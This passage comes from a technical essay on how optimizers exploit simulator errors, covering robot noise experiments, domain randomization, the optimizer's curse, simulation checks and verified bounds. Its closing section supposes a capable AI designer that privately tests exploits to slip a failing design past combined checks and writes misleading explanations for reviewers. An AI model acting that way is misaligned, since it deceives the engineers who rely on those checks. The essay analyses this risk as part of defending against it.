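If a mistake in the model leaves the plasma 3 mm too low, the sum of the error over time keeps growing and changes the command until the error is gone. Some of the TCV controllers had steady errors of this kind, for example in the plasma's elongation.

*Reconstruction-free magnetic control of DIII-D plasma with deep reinforcement learning* (2025) describes training a controller for DIII-D, a large American tokamak, in a simulator that also models the plasma's pressure and temperature. In *Model-resilient multivariable tokamak feedback control using reinforcement learning*, Choi, Nam and Seo (2026) trained a controller for an ITER-sized plasma with one model of heat transport, then tested it with two others and with different heating and density settings. The controller remained robust without retraining, so it is less likely to depend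 on a peculiarity of one heat model. However, all the tests took place in simulation, and they would not reveal an error common to all three versions.

### Too little noise and too much

Random variation played a part in both the antenna and the TCV controller. The classic test of whether it helps is *Noise and The Reality Gap* (Jakobi, Husbands and Harvey, 1995), which evolved neural networks for the Khepera, a simple round robot 5.8 cm across with two wheels and eight sensors for infrared and ambient light. The reality gap is the difference between how a design performs in simulation and how it performs when built.

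They measured the real robot's sensors and motors and fitted a simulation to the data. The simulation updated only every 100 ms. They then evolved neural-network controllers at three noise levels: none, the level observed on the real robot, and double that level. At each level they ran evolution five times on each of two tasks, avoiding obstacles and driving toward a lamp. They then loaded the controllers onto the real robot and scored each one out of 10 on the quality of its simulated behavior, and again out of 10 on how closely its real behavior matched the simulation.

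| Task and noise level | Average quality in simulation | Average match with reality |
|---|---|---|
| Obstacles, no noise | 4.0 | 6.2 |
| Obstacles, observed noise | 6.0 | 8.0 |
| Obstacles, double noise | 4.8 | 6.8 |
| Lamp, no noise | 6.4 | 5.6 |
| Lamp, observed noise | 6.8 | 7.8 |
| Lamp, double noise | 5.8 | 5.4 |

Observed noise gave the best match on both tasks. The researchers awarded the marks subjectively, and each average covers five networks, so the exact differences mean little. The failures in individual cases are more convincing.

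In a simulation without noise, one network learned to avoid obstacles by always turning exactly 90 degrees, which took the simulated robot around the arena forever. A real Khepera never turns by exactly the same angle twice. If each turn is off by about 3 degrees at random, the heading is typically off by 15 degrees after 25 turns. The real robot drifted from its route and hit obstacles because the network ignored the sensors on one side.

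When the noise in the simulation was doubled, evolution exploited it. One network steered toward the lamp with two light sensors, each driving the wheel on the opposite side. When the robot faced the lamp, both sensors were lit too weakly to drive the wheels together. In simulation, the extra noise regularly raised both readings at once, which moved the robot forward. The real robot had less noise, so it jittered from side to side, approached the lamp very slowly and sometimes backed into the rear wall. The network scored 7 out of 10 for its simulated behavior but 2 for how well its real behavior matched the simulation, the lowest match score of the 30 networks.

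### Which exploits noise removes

Noise helps by lowering the average score of exploits that work only under precise conditions. Suppose an exploit earns 100 points if a joint angle is within 0.1 degrees of a certain value and nothing otherwise, while a sound design earns 20 points at any nearby angle. Without noise, the exploit wins. If noise spreads the angle evenly over 1 degree in either direction, the exploit works in a tenth of the trials and averages 10 points, so the sound design wins.

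By the same reasoning, small amounts of random noise don't stop an optimizer from exploiting an error that improves a design's score over a wide range of conditions. Sims's twitching swimmers, for example, could have gained energy even with noisy joints, because the energy error in forward Euler integration does not depend on exact positions.

Jakobi and colleagues also hoped that extra noise would mask the simulation's errors, so that a controller that could handle the noise would also work on the real robot. They call their support for this idea inconclusive and note that the Khepera is probably far easier to simulate than many other robots.

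### Randomized training for walking robots

Modern robot training varies the simulated physics as well as the sensor readings. This method, called domain randomization, chooses random values for properties such as mass and friction, so the controller has to work across many slightly different simulated worlds. Designers hope the real world falls within the same range. They can also randomize colors, lighting and camera position for robots that act on images.

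Zakka and colleagues, who developed MuJoCo Playground, used this method for several real robots. They trained a controller for the four-legged Unitree Go1 on flat ground for five minutes, using two graphics cards, and then refined it on rough ground. None of the controllers below was trained further on the real robot.

| Robot and task | Result on the real robot |
|---|---|
| Go1 walking, handstands and recovery from falls | Worked on grass, concrete and indoor floors |
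| Berkeley Humanoid walking | Worked on rigid, soft and slippery floors |
| Unitree G1 and Booster T1 humanoids walking | Worked on ordinary indoor floors |
| Franka arm turning a block | 30 of 35 trials |
| Franka arm picking up a small block by camera | 12 of 12 trials |
| LEAP hand turning a cube | Median of 3.5 successful turns before a failure |

The walking robots are the most important evidence that simulated training can work despite contact, because every step is a contact. But their results are demonstrations, such as a Go1 recovering from a kick at about 2 m/s, rather than success rates over a fixed number of trials. All the controllers were trained with some form of randomization, so their success doesn't show how much the randomization contributed.

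The LEAP hand did worst, with between 1 and 27 successful turns in each of its ten trials. The cube most often got stuck between the fingers and the palm. Less often, the index finger and thumb locked together, which Zakka and colleagues attribute to flexing in the inexpensive hardware. Randomizing mass and friction would not reproduce this flexing in a simulation with rigid fingers. Zakka and colleagues expect better camera coverage and more accurate collision shapes to help.

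Even a successful transfer can lose some performance. For example, the robot that Tang and colleagues trained with a discount for overlap inserted pegs less reliably in reality than in simulation.

### What the successes share

The antenna, the plasma controllers and the Khepera didn't depend on accurately simulated collisions, the hardest part of a physics engine. Their simulators had to compute currents, magnetic forces or light, and the Khepera was supposed to avoid collisions. The researchers could also check the important equations or fit them to measurements. Walking robots have worked even though their feet must hit the ground, but they have the advantage of feedback. They measure their own motion many times per second and can correct a foot that lands slightly wrong. An antenna can't adjust itself in orbit, so its design had to include the whole allowance for error, which may explain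 why the ST5 engineers put explicit margins into the score.

The researchers also restricted the optimizer's search. Lohn and colleagues allowed only one family of wire antennas, and Degrave and colleagues excluded plasma states that FGE represents poorly. Such limits can rule out good designs along with exploits. For example, the first ST5 search could not have found the single-armed antenna that eventually flew.

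In every case, people tested the real object before relying on it. The antenna passed a chamber test before launch. The plasma controllers ran on research machines, in short experiments that a conventional controller had started. These tests cost far less than a failure would have, and they revealed problems that the simulated scores had left open, such as how hard it was to build branched arms.

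It is harder to tell which precautions made the designs work when built. Jakobi and colleagues changed only the noise level, then compared the results on a real robot. Lohn and colleagues found that antennas evolved with random changes worked over a wider range of frequencies than those evolved without them, but they don't report building an antenna from a search that used neither the random changes nor the gain headroom. NEC4 may have been accurate enough for such an antenna to work too.

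## What the cases share and where they differ

Evolution, reinforcement learning, gradient methods and language models have all produced exploits, in simulators of water, floors, wings and sunlight. Ten of the best documented cases compare as follows:

| Case | Optimizer | Simulator error | How the score rose | What gave it away | What people changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swimming creatures | Evolution | Energy leak in the integrator | Twitching parts drove the body | Unrealistic speed | Integrator |
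| Soft robots | Evolution | Small bodies sank into the floor | The floor pushed them along | Vibrating, drifting motion | Damping, time step, minimum size |
| Aircraft brake | Evolution | Overflow or NaN | A huge force counted as zero | Near-perfect scores at once | Force calculation |
| HalfCheetah | Reinforcement learning, automatic tuning | Unidentified failure at extreme speed | Cartwheels built up speed | Simulator warnings | Nothing reported |
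| Hide-and-seek ramps | Reinforcement learning | Probably contact errors | Seekers lost their ramps | Ramps went through walls | Penalty, in a simpler arena only |
| Checkerboards | Gradient method | Elements too simple | Corner contacts seemed stiff | Visible pattern | Filter |
| Wing section | Gradient method | Mesh too coarse | Blurred shock wave cut the drag | Recalculation on a finer mesh | Mesh |
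| Khepera robot | Evolution | Too much noise | Noise moved the robot forward | Test on the real robot | Nothing (planned comparison) |
| Irregular function | Language model, evolution | Inaccurate integration | Irregular shape inflated the result | A proven maximum | Nothing yet (step functions proposed) |
| Solar panels | Language model, tree search | Missed shadows across tiny gaps | Stacked panels reused the same light | Inspection of top designs | Simulator code |

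In each case, three conditions held:

1. The candidates that the optimizer was allowed to try could trigger the error.
2. The error raised the candidate's score.
3. The search was strong enough to find such a candidate.

Most of the repairs either kept candidates from reaching the numerical error or removed the reward for exploiting it. A better integrator removes the error, a minimum body size keeps candidates away from it, and a penalty offsets the gain from exploiting it. None of the repairs in the table weakened the search.

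### Can a candidate trigger the error?

Whether a bug affects the result depends on the task as well as on the simulator. Lehman and colleagues describe NERO, a 2005 video game in which simulated robots evolve while people play. During its development, robots that were supposed to learn to go around walls evolved a wiggle that exploited a little-known bug in the Torque game engine and let them climb over. The bug would probably have made no difference on open ground.

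Some searches that produced no known exploit lacked this condition. The plasma controller's training ended whenever the plasma entered a state the simulator was known to represent poorly. The creatures that evolved in ODE could not repeat the swimmers' trick because ODE does not simulate water.

Researchers can misjudge what a search can find, though. Lehman and colleagues also describe a search for the fastest gaits of a six-legged robot, one for every combination of how much each foot touched the ground. The team assumed that no gait could keep all six feet off the ground, but evolution found one in which the simulated robot flipped onto its back and walked on its elbows. This was a legitimate solution, but an engineer who assumes that a search won't find a defect could be wrong in the same way.

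### Does the error raise the score?

Many numerical errors don't help an optimizer. Zhou and colleagues found that 650 of the 2,000 stored starting states in LIBERO place objects inside the floor or table, up to 37.7 mm deep. MuJoCo pushes the objects out at up to 1.83 m/s, but they come to rest before the robot acts. The tested policy succeeded in 96.2% of the 130 episodes that began with such overlaps and in 94.8% of the other 270. An optimizer would gain little or nothing from this error.

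An optimizer compares candidates' scores, so an error that adds the same amount to every score leaves the winner unchanged. In RoboDojo, Zhou and colleagues compared eight models, and correcting the results for contact errors did not change their ranking. The coarse mesh made every wing section score worse than it should have, but by different amounts, so the optimizer chose the wrong one.

A candidate that exploits an error also has to score higher than the best one that doesn't, so whether the error matters can depend on the rules. In hide-and-seek, box surfing gave the seekers little advantage until the hiders had locked the ramps. A checkerboard has no advantage over evenly spread material when the penalty exponent is 1, but a fourfold advantage when it is 3.

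### Is the search strong enough?

The HalfCheetah study is the best test of this condition because it varied the search while keeping the simulator and the score the same. A tuner that replaced poorly performing agents mostly failed to find the cartwheel when it tuned the planner, but other tuners found it.

Zhang and colleagues also applied automatic tuning to four other simulated tasks but report a broken simulation only in HalfCheetah. Two of the others, Pusher and Reacher, reward closeness to a target, so extreme speed would earn nothing. But Hopper and a six-legged robot called Daisy reward forward speed, as HalfCheetah does. Tuning improved the return 1.5 to 2 times in Hopper and about 10 times in HalfCheetah. So a strong search and a reward for speed were not enough to break the simulation. Either these bodies could not trigger a similar failure or the search missed it.

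A search's typical candidate is a poor guide to its best one. When researchers used methods with fixed settings to tune HalfCheetah's neural networks, most of the settings they tried led to returns close to zero. But agents retrained with the best of these settings earned the highest returns of all.

A strong search doesn't have to be sophisticated. Lehman and colleagues report that a simple version of a decades-old evolutionary algorithm learned to play the Atari game Q*bert and found a bug that was unknown even to the game's original developers, despite decades of people playing it. Exploiting the bug raised the best known score from around 24,000 to nearly a million.

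### Selection with random errors

Even in a simulator without defects, noisy scores will tend to make the winner's score too high. *The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) describes this effect for business decisions, but the mathematics applies to any search that keeps the highest score.

Suppose that N candidates are equally good and that each score contains an independent random error from a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1. Let F(v) be the probability that one error is below v. The probability that all N are below v is then

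F(v)ᴺ

With more candidates, it is less likely that all their errors stay below any given value, so the highest error tends to be larger. With 10 candidates, the winner looks better than it is by about 1.5 standard deviations on average. The gap is about 3.2 standard deviations with 1,000 candidates and 4.9 with 1,000,000.

Zhou and colleagues ran a robot benchmark's can task three times with the policy LingBot-VA, which succeeded in 23, 24 and 20 of 30 episodes. The standard deviation of the success rate is about 7 percentage points. If ten equally good policies each had one run with that much variation, the highest score would be about 11 points too high on average.

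The effect does not require a normal distribution. Ben-Haim (2019), in *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse*, gives a short proof that needs only errors that average zero for each candidate:

- The winner's score is at least as high as the score of the candidate that is truly best.
- On average, the truly best candidate's score equals its real value.
- That real value is at least as high as the winner's real value.

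On average, then, the winner's score is at least as high as its real value.

Real differences between candidates reduce the effect, but more slowly than Smith and Winkler first reported. Their example has three candidates whose true values are evenly spaced. The corrected figures come from *Correction to "The Optimizer's Curse"* (2007):

| Gap between neighboring true values (standard deviations) | Chance of choosing the best candidate | Average overestimate, as first printed | Average overestimate, corrected |
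|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 33% | 0.85 | 0.85 |
| 1 | 73% | 0.22 | 0.54 |
| 2 | 92% | 0.05 | 0.21 |
| 3 | 98% | 0.00 | 0.07 |

Their remedy is to combine each score with a prior estimate. If real quality and random error are both normally distributed with equal variance, the best estimate of the winner's quality is halfway between its score and the average. Applying the same discount to every candidate corrects the expected quality but leaves their order unchanged, so the same candidate still wins.

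Muratore, Gienger and Peters (2019), in *Assessing Transferability from Simulation to Reality for Reinforcement Learning*, derive a similar bias for robots trained with domain randomization. The optimizer sees only n randomized worlds. They define the simulation optimization bias as

bias = average of the best score found in n worlds − best possible average score over all worlds

The bias is never negative. Suppose a robot has to lift a box that is equally likely to be heavy or light. One grip scores 10 with a heavy box and 0 with a light one, and another grip does the opposite, so each averages 5 over all worlds. An optimizer that trains in a single world always finds a grip that scores 10 there, so the bias is 5. With two training worlds, the boxes differ half the time, and then both grips average 5 in training and the bias is 0. The bias is still 5 when the boxes match, so it averages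 2.5. With 100 worlds, the average is about 0.4.

Muratore and colleagues use this result to decide when to stop training. Their algorithm estimates how far the current controller falls short of the best one for a sample of worlds, and stops when the gap is small enough. The resulting controllers worked on two real balancing machines without further training.

### Why simulator defects are worse than random errors

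Rerunning the winning design with new random values changes the random error, and the second score is unbiased because it wasn't used to select the design. A defect in the simulator, however, such as an overflow triggered by the design's shape, usually recurs in every run, so averaging a thousand runs gives a precise but wrong score.

Training in more simulated worlds has the same limitation. Muratore and colleagues assume that the average over the sampled worlds is an unbiased estimate of the true average. Random masses and friction can satisfy this assumption if the real values fall within the same range. But if every simulated world uses the same faulty contact solver, the bias that Muratore and colleagues describe can shrink toward zero while the controller continues to exploit the solver.

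Defects can also produce much larger errors than random variation does. If random errors are normally distributed, going from 1,000 to 1,000,000 candidates adds only 1.6 standard deviations to the winner's expected error, but errors from defects have no comparable limit. The Q*bert bug produced a score about 40 times the previous best, and the disconnected beam in the study of QR patterns was almost three million times as flexible as its computed score implied.

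Such a defect has to occur only once to decide the search. If it affects a fraction p of candidates, the chance of finding it in N independent tries is

1 − (1 − p)ᴺ

With p = 1/100,000, this compares with random error as follows:

| Candidates tested | Winner's average random error (standard deviations) | Chance of finding the defect |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.5 | 0.01% |
| 1,000 | 3.2 | 1% |
| 100,000 | 4.4 | 63% |
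| 1,000,000 | 4.9 | 99.995% |

Real searches do not make independent tries, so these figures are only a rough guide. Suppose exploiting a defect requires two unusual features, each of which appears in one of every 1,000 random changes. Both appear together once in a million. But if the first feature raises the score a little by itself, the search keeps it and needs about another 1,000 tries to add the second, for a total of about 2,000. Dependence can also make a defect harder to find, because a search that settles early on one kind of design may never try one that exploits the defect.

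### How good the evidence is

We can't tell from these cases how often exploits happen. Lehman and colleagues received more than 90 stories, but the community that submitted them could have run a thousand experiments or a hundred thousand. Many of the 32 stories they chose as "greatest hits" aren't exploits, since the collection also covers legitimate solutions and parallels with biology. They conclude that surprises are common, but a curated set can't support that without a count of ordinary runs.

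Underreporting can also make exploits seem rarer than they are, as Bentley's complaint about unpublished bugs suggests. Lehman and colleagues expect that for every story they received, people have already forgotten many others.

Exploits that nobody noticed may be a bigger gap in this set of cases. In eight of the ten cases in the first table, the simulation produced something conspicuous, such as an impossible score or a ramp passing through a wall. The wing section looked reasonable until researchers used a finer mesh, and the Khepera result looked reasonable until they used a real robot. A creature that swims 10% faster because of an energy leak would probably look like a good swimmer.

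Recognizing a bad result can take expertise. In one of Lehman and colleagues' anecdotes, Marc Schoenauer used an evolutionary algorithm to infer underground rock layers from the echoes of explosions. The layouts scored very well on a standard criterion, but an expert said that nobody with even slight experience of seismic data could accept them. An error in Smith and Winkler's own simulation model produced wrong figures that were plausible enough to reach print. Tim Nieman of Geomatrix Consultants alerted them to the mistake.

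Counting every result that looks too good as an exploit would overstate their number, because some of these results are legitimate. Babak Hodjat's evolved solution to a logic problem used fewer rules than seemed possible, so his team expected to find a bug in the scoring. They tested every possible input and the solution was correct, because it relied on the order in which the program evaluated its rules.

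A systematic audit can estimate an error rate by checking both the errors a detector flags and episodes without a flag. People who checked the contact errors flagged by Zhou and colleagues' detector found that only 26% in RoboLab and 30% in RoboDojo were real. They also checked 200 unflagged episodes and found one missed error. However, the policies in that audit were not optimizing against the errors. None of the ten cases includes a similar audit of all the candidates a search produced.

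Sims warned that evolving creatures would "inevitably" exploit simulator errors. Muratore and colleagues are just as categorical about optimization methods in general exploiting simulator imperfections. This is right in the long run for an error that candidates can trigger and that raises the score, because the chance of missing it approaches zero as independent tries accumulate. In a limited search, the chance of finding it depends on how rare the error is and how many candidates are tested. A typical run by Sims tested about 24,000 creatures, which would give a 21% chance of finding an error that affects one in 100,000. Twenty such runs would give a 99% chance. Sims made many runs, so "inevitably" was a reasonable warning for his own work, but it is too strong for a short search or for an error that brings no advantage.

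The runs without reported exploits are too few to be conclusive. Miconi and Channon reported no exploits in 15 evolutions. Even if none occurred, that result would be compatible, at 95% confidence, with exploits in up to 18% of such runs.

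## What the cases predict for AI designs checked only in simulation

When an AI system designs a bracket, an antenna or a robot, a simulated score may be the only evidence that the design works. The earlier cases support most of an argument against relying on such a score:

1. The simulator gives wrong results for some candidates. Comparisons between engines, between meshes and with real machines show this directly.
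2. Some of these errors raise the score. Every documented exploit is an example, although many other errors lower the score or leave it unchanged.
3. If the optimizer can reach a candidate with such an error, a strong enough search will probably find it. The HalfCheetah study is the best evidence.
4. The optimizer returns the candidate with the highest score, so it returns the exploit whenever the exploit outscores the best sound design. This follows from what an optimizer does.
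5. The winner of a strong search therefore tends to score well whether or not it works, so its high score is weak evidence that it does. How weak depends on how often exploits beat sound designs, and the recorded cases don't establish that.

Applying this conclusion to AI designs in general is extrapolation, because most of the cases come from robotics and simulated creatures and few come from other kinds of engineering. A more capable designer would also find more good designs, so the problem grows with capability only if the designer's ability to find exploits improves faster than its ability to find good designs.

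The closest direct test is *RoboBuilder* (Nehme, Nam and colleagues, 2026), in which coding agents designed robots from brick-compatible parts and motors to cross obstacles such as a wall, a gap or a rope. The designs ran in MuJoCo, at first with part properties taken from public data and estimates. Fifteen designs passed in simulation. The researchers built all of them, but none crossed the real course in 44 attempts.

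An agent then corrected the simulator using bench measurements and videos of real runs. For example, a friction pin held 4.5 N mm, not the assumed 24.5 N mm. Of the later designs that passed in the corrected simulator, 66% crossed the real course. The rate ranged from 77% at the easiest level to 42% at the hardest.

Numerical exploits don't seem to have caused most of these failures. In the first 15 robots, tyres slipped, joints pulled apart, gears moved out of mesh and loads shifted, and the simulator had omitted or misjudged these effects. A smaller time step would not have corrected that. The experiment therefore supports the argument's conclusion that a simulated pass can be weak evidence, but mostly because the simulated physics was incomplete or inaccurate rather than because of numerical exploits. It also shows that calibration can make a pass much more informative.

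### The simulator as a target and as a test

A simulator gives better evidence about a finished design than about a design that an optimizer produced by searching against it. Suppose that 30% of proposed designs are sound, and that the simulator passes 95% of sound designs and 10% of flawed ones. If an engineer develops a design without the simulator and then runs it once, the probability that a passing design is sound is

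0.3 × 0.95 / (0.3 × 0.95 + 0.7 × 0.1) = 80%

Now suppose an optimizer revises the design until it passes. Every design it returns has passed, so passing no longer helps separate sound designs from flawed ones. The probability that the result is sound depends on whether the search first reaches a sound design that passes or a flawed one that passes, and could be higher or lower than 30%.

*Auditing a Learned Simulator for Legged Robots* (2026) examines simulators in which a neural network predicts the next state of the four-legged robot ANYmal D. The networks were accurate on recordings they had not seen in training. But policies trained in these simulators with reinforcement learning fell in at most 0.2% of 512 episodes there and in all 80 episodes outside them. None of the 10,000 recorded rows of training data showed a fall, so the networks had no examples from which to learn to predict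 one. The cause was this gap in the data rather than a numerical artifact, but the networks' accuracy on recordings did not reveal it.

A second simulator can restore some of the lost evidence if it makes different errors from the first and the optimizer never had access to it. The airflow researchers did something similar when they recomputed the drag of each finished wing section on a much finer mesh.

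A second simulator becomes a less reliable check with repeated use. If 10% of flawed designs pass it and an engineer submits ten unrelated flawed designs, the chance that at least one passes is 1 − 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 65%. After a design fails, finding the cause is therefore better than rerunning the search until one passes.

### Checks inside the simulation

Engineers can also test the winning design within the simulator. Each check exposes some of the known errors and misses others:

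| Check | Would probably expose | Could miss |
|---|---|---|
| Smaller time step or finer mesh | Twitching swimmers, blurred shock wave | False contact in PhysX |
| Energy and momentum accounting | Launched can, jumpers that hit themselves | Checkerboards |
| Limits on speed, force and overlap | Launched can, ramps pushed through walls | Wing section |
| Small perturbations | Khepera robot that relied on exact turns | Twitching swimmers |
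| Review of how the design works | Floating solar panels, checkerboards | Wing section |

**Refinement tests.** Take a body part that swings at ω = 10 radians per second without friction or a motor. Its energy should stay constant. Forward Euler, the simple integrator that may have driven Sims's swimmers, multiplies the energy by 1 + (hω)² at each step of length h. After one second, the results are:

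| Time step | Number of steps | Energy relative to the start |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 s | 100 | 2.70 |
| 0.005 s | 200 | 1.65 |
| 0.0025 s | 400 | 1.28 |
| Exact solution | | 1 |

An engineer who didn't know the exact answer could still see that the result had not settled, since the last halving of the step lowered the energy by 22%. The engineer could also estimate the answer from the natural logarithms of the three factors, which are 0.995, 0.499 and 0.250. Each halving of the step about halves the logarithm, so the logarithm approaches zero and the factor approaches 1.

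A refinement test should include the design's competitors, because their scores change too and the purpose is to see whether the winner keeps its lead. The controller should also keep sending commands at the same simulated times, or the test will change the robot's behavior as well as the accuracy of the physics.

A different outcome after a change to the simulator does not prove that the original result relied on an error. Zhou and colleagues replayed failed attempts to put a can in a basket, this time limiting the depenetration speed (how fast the simulator pushes overlapping objects apart) from the first step. Two of the failures became successes, even though neither had contained a launch. Small changes early in a run can alter every later contact, so comparing average scores over many starting positions is more reliable than comparing single runs.

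An unchanged outcome doesn't prove accuracy either, because some errors survive refinement. The false contact in PhysX may persist with a smaller step, because a fixed geometric threshold caused it. Zhou and colleagues don't report a run with a smaller step, but they did vary the distance at which the engine starts to generate contacts. Reducing it from 10 mm to 1 mm shortly before the first launch cut the number of episodes with a launch from 37 to 4. Engineers should therefore vary other numerical settings as well as the step.

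**Energy and momentum.** An energy account compares two quantities:

unexplained energy = gain in stored energy + losses to friction and damping − work done by motors and other outside forces

A positive result means the engine created energy, as it did when it launched the can. Momentum accounting catches different errors and would flag box surfing in hide-and-seek, which relied on a missing reaction force.

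Some exploits pass an energy balance check. In a checkerboard structure, the simulated stiffness is wrong, but the energy stored in the material still matches the work done by the load.

Checking for impossible speeds can be easier than tracking all the energy in a simulation. Zhou and colleagues ran 13 difficult contact scenes without motors, in which no body should move much faster than free fall allows. MuJoCo passed all 13. In PhysX, a heavy cube landed on a light one, and the light cube shot away at 63 m/s, almost five times the free-fall speed. The newer triangle threshold did not change this, because the overlap was real.

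*RoboARC* (2026), a collection of physical puzzles for robots, limits how far objects may overlap. For nine families of puzzles with rigid parts, the grader's limits are 2 mm for an overlap lasting a quarter of a second and 3 mm at any single check. An audit replayed 250 solved runs from 16 puzzle families and measured every contact at least four times as often as the grader does. The deepest overlap between two puzzle parts was 1.22 mm. Overlap was worse with flexible parts, and in one run a robot finger sank into a cord by 81% of the radius of one of the cord's links.

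**Perturbations.** Robots in *RoboBuilder* had to pass in simulation from three starts: the planned one, one shifted by 1 mm and one delayed by 50 ms. About a third of the designs that passed still failed when built. At the two easier levels, the agents watched videos of the failures and redesigned the robots. The redesigns had to pass at least three of five simulations with random changes to motor speed, torque and timing. Of the 17 that did, 13 worked on the real course. The videos probably explain much of this success, but Nehme and colleagues don't separate their effect from that of the perturbations.

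A reviewer can ask where the design's advantage comes from and whether a real object could have it. Someone can also look for exploits in the simulator before the design search begins. In *Gym-Anything for Robotics* (Aggarwal and Welleck, 2026), AI agents wrote 25 robot simulations, and another agent tried to break each one using only actions the robot was allowed to take. It found a real defect in about three quarters of them. In a football simulation, pushing the ball into the turf launched it at high speed. The agents that wrote the simulations then repaired the defects and repeated each attack to verify the repair. This is a good way to find exploits early, but it cannot show that none remain.

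### When a check becomes part of the score

Engineers may build checks for simulator errors into the score so that the search avoids the exploits those checks detect. But the optimizer still favors designs whose scores benefit from other errors, so the remaining exploits are ones that pass the checks.

The solar-panel search followed this pattern. After Brenner and colleagues penalized floating panels, the search produced slivers and stacked panels instead. The second exploit was harder to recognize because a gap of less than a millimeter is much less obvious in a picture than a floating panel.

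An optimizer can also find designs that exploit numerical errors while staying within a check's tolerance. Suppose the score rejects any design that gains more than 1% energy in a single 10 ms step. Under forward Euler, a part that swings at 9.5 radians per second gains 0.9% per step and passes, but after one second it has about 2.5 times its original energy. A limit on the total gain would catch it. Similarly, a limit of 2 mm on overlap would allow the 1 mm overlap that let a misaligned peg slide into its hole in NVIDIA's insertion task.

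Including checks in the score is still worthwhile because they reduce how much an exploit can raise it. They work best when any remaining error can only lower the score, as with the repaired triangle-counting program for AlphaEvolve. Otherwise, engineers should keep at least one check out of the search and apply it to the finished design.

### Do people catch exploits anyway?

Many exploits look absurd, and inspection caught most of the best documented ones. But the record leaves out exploits that nobody noticed, so it doesn't show that a competent engineer would reliably reject them.

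A small error, such as a tyre that grips slightly too well, can look normal on video. An error with an obvious effect can still be hard to diagnose. The PhysX launches happened between two camera frames, so a video shows the can flying but not the cause.

Real-world testing filters out exploits better than simulation does. In his Interconnects post on the cartwheeling cheetah, Nathan Lambert argues that the difference between simulation and reality prevents some of the most exploitative behavior in robotics. In digital tasks such as banking or scheduling, he says, the agent acts in the same environment it optimizes, so an exploit that works in training also works in use. Lambert is writing about deploying learning systems, not about using simulators to check an AI's answers. Still, his point about robots applies only if someone tries the behavior on a real one, and people who accept a design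 on its simulated score alone skip that test.

### Do validated engineering codes solve the problem?

Engineers have tested many simulation programs against experiments for decades, which is a strong objection to generalizing from these cases. For example, the antenna code NEC4 solves well-established equations, and the antennas evolved with it worked.

Validation covers the kinds of design that people tested, and an optimizer may produce designs outside that range. *Theoretical Foundations and Effective Algorithms for Policy-Aware Simulator Learning* (2026) points out that a learned simulator can be 99% accurate on average and still fail on one crucial transition that a policy learns to visit repeatedly. In that case, an error that affects 1% of the test data could affect nearly every step of the optimized behavior. The paper therefore treats simulator training as a game between the simulator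 and a policy that looks for its errors.

The walking policies for ANYmal D left the tested range. Their simulated states and commands were 6.6 to 7.9 times as far from the training data as those of a policy that the simulator's original developers trained.

These results apply less strongly to conventional engineering codes. An antenna code still solves the equations of electromagnetism for an unfamiliar antenna, while a neural network has little basis for its predictions outside its training data. But a conventional code can contain faults that ordinary use does not reveal, as PhysX and the aircraft brake simulator did. Validation is most convincing when the search stays within the validated range, and engineers can enforce that limit, as the plasma researchers did.

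### Can a proof bound the error?

Verified simulation replaces a single approximate result with a range that provably contains the exact solution. Qian and Platzer (2026), in *Proof Checking Continuous Reachability*, give a small example. A quantity x grows at the rate x², starts at some value z between 1 and 1.25, and evolves for 1/8 of a second. A simple approximation is

x(t) ≈ z + z²t

To bound its error, the method works as follows:

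1. Guess that the approximation is never wrong by more than 0.125.
2. Put every function within that band into the growth equation and compute limits on the result, using ranges of numbers instead of single numbers.
3. Compare the result with the guess. Here the new error lies between −0.047 and 0.082, which is inside the original band.
4. Apply a theorem which guarantees that, if the band maps into itself in this way, the true solution lies inside it.

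The exact solution is z/(1 − zt), so the largest real error is about 0.036. The bound is loose but correct. For longer simulations, the range at the end of one step becomes the starting range for the next. The program always rounds the limits outward, so rounding does not invalidate the result.

An optimizer that scored each design by the worst value in its range could not gain from numerical error. But ranges can grow until they are useless, and computing tight ones takes time. Two reports from a 2026 competition, both titled *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report*, show what current tools can do. Althoff, Carraro and colleagues (2026) cover systems with linear equations, and Geretti, Alexandre dit Sandretto and colleagues (2026) cover nonlinear ones.

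| Problem | Size | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Vibrating beam (linear) | 2,000 variables | Verified in 4 to 869 seconds |
| Heat flow in a block (linear) | 125,000 variables | Verified in about 20 minutes by the faster tool |
| Heat flow in a block (linear) | 1,000,000 variables | No tool solved it |
| Car avoiding a collision (nonlinear) | 10 variables | Three of six tools verified it, in 32 to 573 seconds |
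| Chemical reaction (nonlinear) | 3 variables | From 0.2 seconds to almost 2 hours |

Contact is harder still. If each of ten contacts can stick, slide or separate, there are 3¹⁰, or 59,049, possible combinations. Some methods offer a narrower guarantee. Rigid IPC, a contact method for solid bodies, ensures that no step ends with two bodies overlapping, and it passed all 13 difficult contact scenes in Zhou and colleagues' test. But *A Convex Formulation of Material Points and Rigid Bodies with GPU-Accelerated Async-Coupling* (2025) notes that the underlying approach is not guaranteed to reach a solution when there is friction. The computed motion can also be inaccurate even if no bodies overlap.

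The proving software can contain errors too. Qian and Platzer wrote a separate program that checks the bounds other tools produce. It accepted all eight proofs from Ariadne and rejected all nine from Flow* and JuliaReach. The rejections led the researchers to bugs in both tools, and they could construct other problems where the computed range did not contain the solution, though a rejected proof does not by itself mean that the bounds are wrong. An optimizer that searched against such a tool could exploit these bugs. Independent proof checking is a good defense, and it took at most about half an hour for each of the eight accepted proofs.

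Even a correct proof applies only to the equations the engineer entered. In the heat problem, the maximum temperature at the center of the block is 0.0297 for a mesh with 10 points per side and 0.0116 for one with 50. A tool can prove both figures because each is right for its own equations, but the coarse mesh describes the real block badly. A refinement test would reveal this, but neither it nor a proof would have revealed that the pins in *RoboBuilder* were less than a fifth as strong as assumed.

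### A designer that knows the checks

In most of these cases, the optimizer did not know about the checks and had no preference for flawed designs. A capable AI system might know which tests a design must pass and want people to accept one that will fail when built.

Combining checks protects less against a designer that can test exploits privately than against a blind search. If three independent checks each miss 10% of exploits, an exploit found by blind search has a 1 in 1,000 chance of passing all three. But if a designer can privately test 5,000 exploits, about five should pass, and it needs only one. It could choose an error that does not depend on the time step, keeps the energy balance intact and tolerates small perturbations, and it could also write the explanation that the reviewer reads.

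A design might pass in simulation and fail in reality without exploiting a numerical error. Someone who knew the real strength of the *RoboBuilder* pins could design a robot that breaks on the course but passes every check in the original simulator, because the simulator's inputs include the wrong pin strength.

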